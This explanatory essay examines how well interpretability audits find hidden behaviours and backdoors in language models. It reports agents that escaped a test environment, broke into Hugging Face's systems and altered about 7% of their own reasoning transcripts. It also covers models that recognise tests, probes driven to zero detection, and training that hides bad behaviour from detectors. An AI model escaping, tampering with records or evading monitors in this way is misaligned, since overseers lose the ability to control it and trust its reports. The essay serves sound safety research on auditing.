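If the auditor examined each of ten clean models three times and raised no false alarms in the 30 audits, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. If the three audits of each model tend to agree, the evidence is closer to ten independent tests, and the rate could be as high as 26%. The rate matters because most alarms are false when hidden behaviour is rare, as with detectors for harmful text.

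A neuron comparison is likely to raise false alarms. Any finetuning changes some neurons more than others, so the comparison always returns a list of changed neurons, and an auditor that expects a secret can usually invent one to explain the list. A harmless adapter for a recipe website would also have changed cooking neurons.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with behaviours planted in their instructions. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings seemed, or only for being right about the planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and used training targets of which half had no planted behaviour. The new auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit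 quality, on which the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. It had also switched from pressing the target to disclose hidden behaviour to running controlled experiments on it.

The Fellows' auditor didn't go through this training, so it may not have the same fault. But Rosu and Wang needed the clean targets to keep false alarms low in their experiments, which is a good reason to publish results on clean models beside every success rate.

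### Forty-four misses

With the best set of tools, the auditor was still wrong in about 44 of 174 audits, which covered 58 models three times each. Repeating an audit helps if the failures are independent, but not if the auditor fails on the same models every time. If each audit had an independent 25% chance of failing, all three audits would fail for only 1.6% of models, or about one of the 58. If the failures were concentrated on the same models, all three audits could have failed for as many as 14.

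Repeating an audit also helps less than one would expect from these numbers. Suppose three audits of the same model report three different secrets, and one report is correct. The researchers can tell which one because they already know the secret, but an auditor of a new model would have to test all three.

Even the 75% may not apply outside the experiment. Researchers planted the behaviours, so the test covers only those they thought of. Most planted behaviours also come from training on a narrow topic, which makes them unusually easy to spot. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the topic. In a forum post of the same title, they report that the bias appears even on unrelated text, and warn that these models may not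 be realistic stand-ins for models with broad training. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data, which a developer could do without meaning to hide anything, removed most of the traces.

An audit's success also depends on how the model learned the behaviour. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* tests a method that, like the pushes in the blind audit, uses the main directions of weight change. The method succeeded 85–98% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but only 18–38% of the time, close to the baseline, on those that had learned it from example conversations. Both groups came from AuditBench, a public set of test models, so a success rate can depend mostly on the mix of models in the test. Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench for the finding that the auditing systems developers use in practice largely fail on targets hardened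 to resist them.

Comparing a company's main model with its base version would be harder still, because the difference includes everything that turned a text predictor into an assistant, rather than a small adapter for one topic. An unwanted aim would be a small change among a great many others.

The blind audit is good evidence that neuron readings help an auditor search for hidden behaviour. An auditor who finds something can check it, for instance by typing "2027" and seeing whether the food appears. But an auditor who finds nothing has no result to check, so the audit can't certify that the model has no hidden behaviour.

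### Finding a backdoor and switching it off

An engineer who suspects a backdoor might hope to disable it without finding the trigger. In the post *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters.

They had in mind "abliterated" models, which are open models from which someone has removed the direction responsible for refusals, so that they comply with almost any request. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names. Most come from individuals, and their weights all differ from the originals, so a user who sees a difference can't conclude that somebody has added a backdoor. Comparing neurons would have the same problem, because a user would have to tell changes caused by a backdoor from those caused by abliteration.

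The team made a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to build simple probes for "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that behave well until they see a trigger. Steering along this direction switched off backdoors no better than steering along random ones, and no single steering strength worked across a family of models without breaking them. A direction made from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger wouldn't need to search for it.

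This doesn't refute the original probes, which were for detection. Like the H-neurons, a direction can predict a behaviour without controlling it. Harabor and colleagues also didn't test single neurons. But someone who had steered only along the probe direction, and occasionally seen a backdoor weaken, could easily have reported a partial success. The random directions showed that any large push has about the same effect. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, much as multiple-choice exams made unlearning look more thorough than it was.

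### After a model passes

Critics worry less about an audit's misses than about what people do when a model passes. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous hidden aim, and the audit never raises false alarms. The chance that remains after a pass depends on how often the audit catches aims of that kind:

| Share of such aims that the audit catches | Chance of a hidden aim after a pass |
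|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

At the blind audit's 75% success rate, a pass is valuable evidence that cuts the risk to about a quarter. But the company doesn't know which row applies to its model. The 75% comes from behaviours planted in small adapters, and an aim that arose by itself over months of training might belong in the bottom row, where a pass means almost nothing. If it does, a company that reads its result from the second row would be overconfident, and might release a model that it would have held back if it had run no audit and known that it was uncertain.

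Training against an audit makes this worse. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, pointed out that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Discarding the models that fail an audit has a similar effect. If 20 of 100 candidate models have a hidden aim and a company discards the 15 that the audit catches, five of the remaining 85 still have one. This reduces the share of models with a hidden aim from 20% to about 6%. But the audit has already missed all five, so if they are of a kind it can't detect, running it again will make the company more confident without giving it any new information.

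A model might also work against the audit. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), an essay in favour of monitoring models from the inside, cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that cut a probe's detection rate to zero. This required access to the probe or control over the model's training. Either is hard for an outside attacker to get, but the developer's own training process meets the requirement whenever the probe's readings affect the reward.

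Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a system as complex as a large language model may have no short explanation in terms of its parts, and that researchers should study its higher-level representations instead. If they are right, a list of neurons could be labelled accurately and still leave out whatever produces the behaviour. The toxic neurons are a small example, since their labels were right but the neurons accounted for only a small part of what safety training had done.

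Neuron labels are improving, but even if they covered 99% of a model, an auditor would still have to show that the remaining 1% is harmless, because it could easily contain a rare dangerous behaviour.

### The case for another imperfect layer

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, accepts much of this, and titled a 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. But in a passage that Henry quotes, Nanda calls interpretability one layer of a defence in depth, which adds value "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated" from the other layers. Nanda similarly told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that partial insight is useful if other techniques fill in the gaps.

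When an audit combines two checks, whether they miss the same models matters more than how accurate each one is. Suppose 100 models have a hidden aim. Tests of their behaviour miss 20, and a check of their internals misses 40. If the failures are independent, about eight models get past both. If the internal check catches only models that the tests had already caught, 20 get past, and the check has added nothing. If a company trusts the internal check so much that it drops the tests, 40 get past. So Nanda and the critics can both be right, because the effect of the internal check depends on whether the company adds it to the tests or replaces them with it.

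There is some evidence that internal checks fail differently from behavioural tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Researchers steered it away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. Henry notes that some of these directions came from comparing a sentence that presented a scenario as fictional with one that presented it as real. Under this steering, the model mentioned the suspicion less, and with some directions it took the harmful action in up to 8–9% of cases, though most settings gave 0–5%. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

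This doesn't mean the model had been scheming. Even the worst result was slightly better than the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. But the researchers learned by changing activations that the score of zero was misleading. The random control also gave the expected result, unlike in *Ghost Hunt*.

Henry's other example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent can't edit its activations the way it edits a log file,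 so a record of them would have been a useful second source. Nobody had such a record, and by the time of the investigation OpenAI's own researchers could no longer query the main model involved.

That is a reason to collect internal evidence, but not to prefer neurons over probes or other tools. It also doesn't show that anyone could have interpreted the evidence. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's admission that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods, which is what happened here.

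### What the laboratories do now

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that its team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which have a clear outcome and stand in for the real goal. For the Sonnet 4.5 problem, the proxy task is to make a model stop treating a test as a test. The team recommends starting with the simplest method that might work.

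The change came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 improving them on measures such as reconstruction error, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a better score would let anyone do. The team learned more by trying them on actual tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on interpretable features to handle unfamiliar text better, but they mostly didn't. It is similarly unclear what Goodfire's sparsity results for neurons would let an auditor do, since a loss that rises by only 2.9% doesn't show which hidden behaviours the remaining neurons would reveal.

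In a comment on the post, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter had almost the opposite complaint, that aiming for modest, measurable gains means giving up on the discoveries that could solve the problem. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal by arguing that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and by pointing to progress on sparse circuits. The correct prediction about nested lists supports this, though the model was small and built to be easy to interpret.

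Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly moved away from trying to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. The two main applications are catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

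Lindsey's reasons mostly concern changes in the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As what a model writes becomes less informative, even unreliable methods of examining its activations become more useful.

Neither laboratory has built its new programme around neurons. Google DeepMind's main examples use steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Lindsey describes internal monitoring as inspecting a model's activations, which could mean neurons, probes or something else. The neuron audit came from Anthropic's Fellows Program and used open models.

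Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, among other tools, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The better the rebuilt vector matches the original, the more the description must have captured. In their experiments, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

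The tool helped researchers trace why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in another language. The tool also revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

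But the descriptions can contain false details, such as naming a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other means, such as inspecting the training data. Neuron labels need the same checks. If somebody checks a wrong label, it only wastes some of an auditor's time, but checking labels won't reveal a behaviour that none of them point to.
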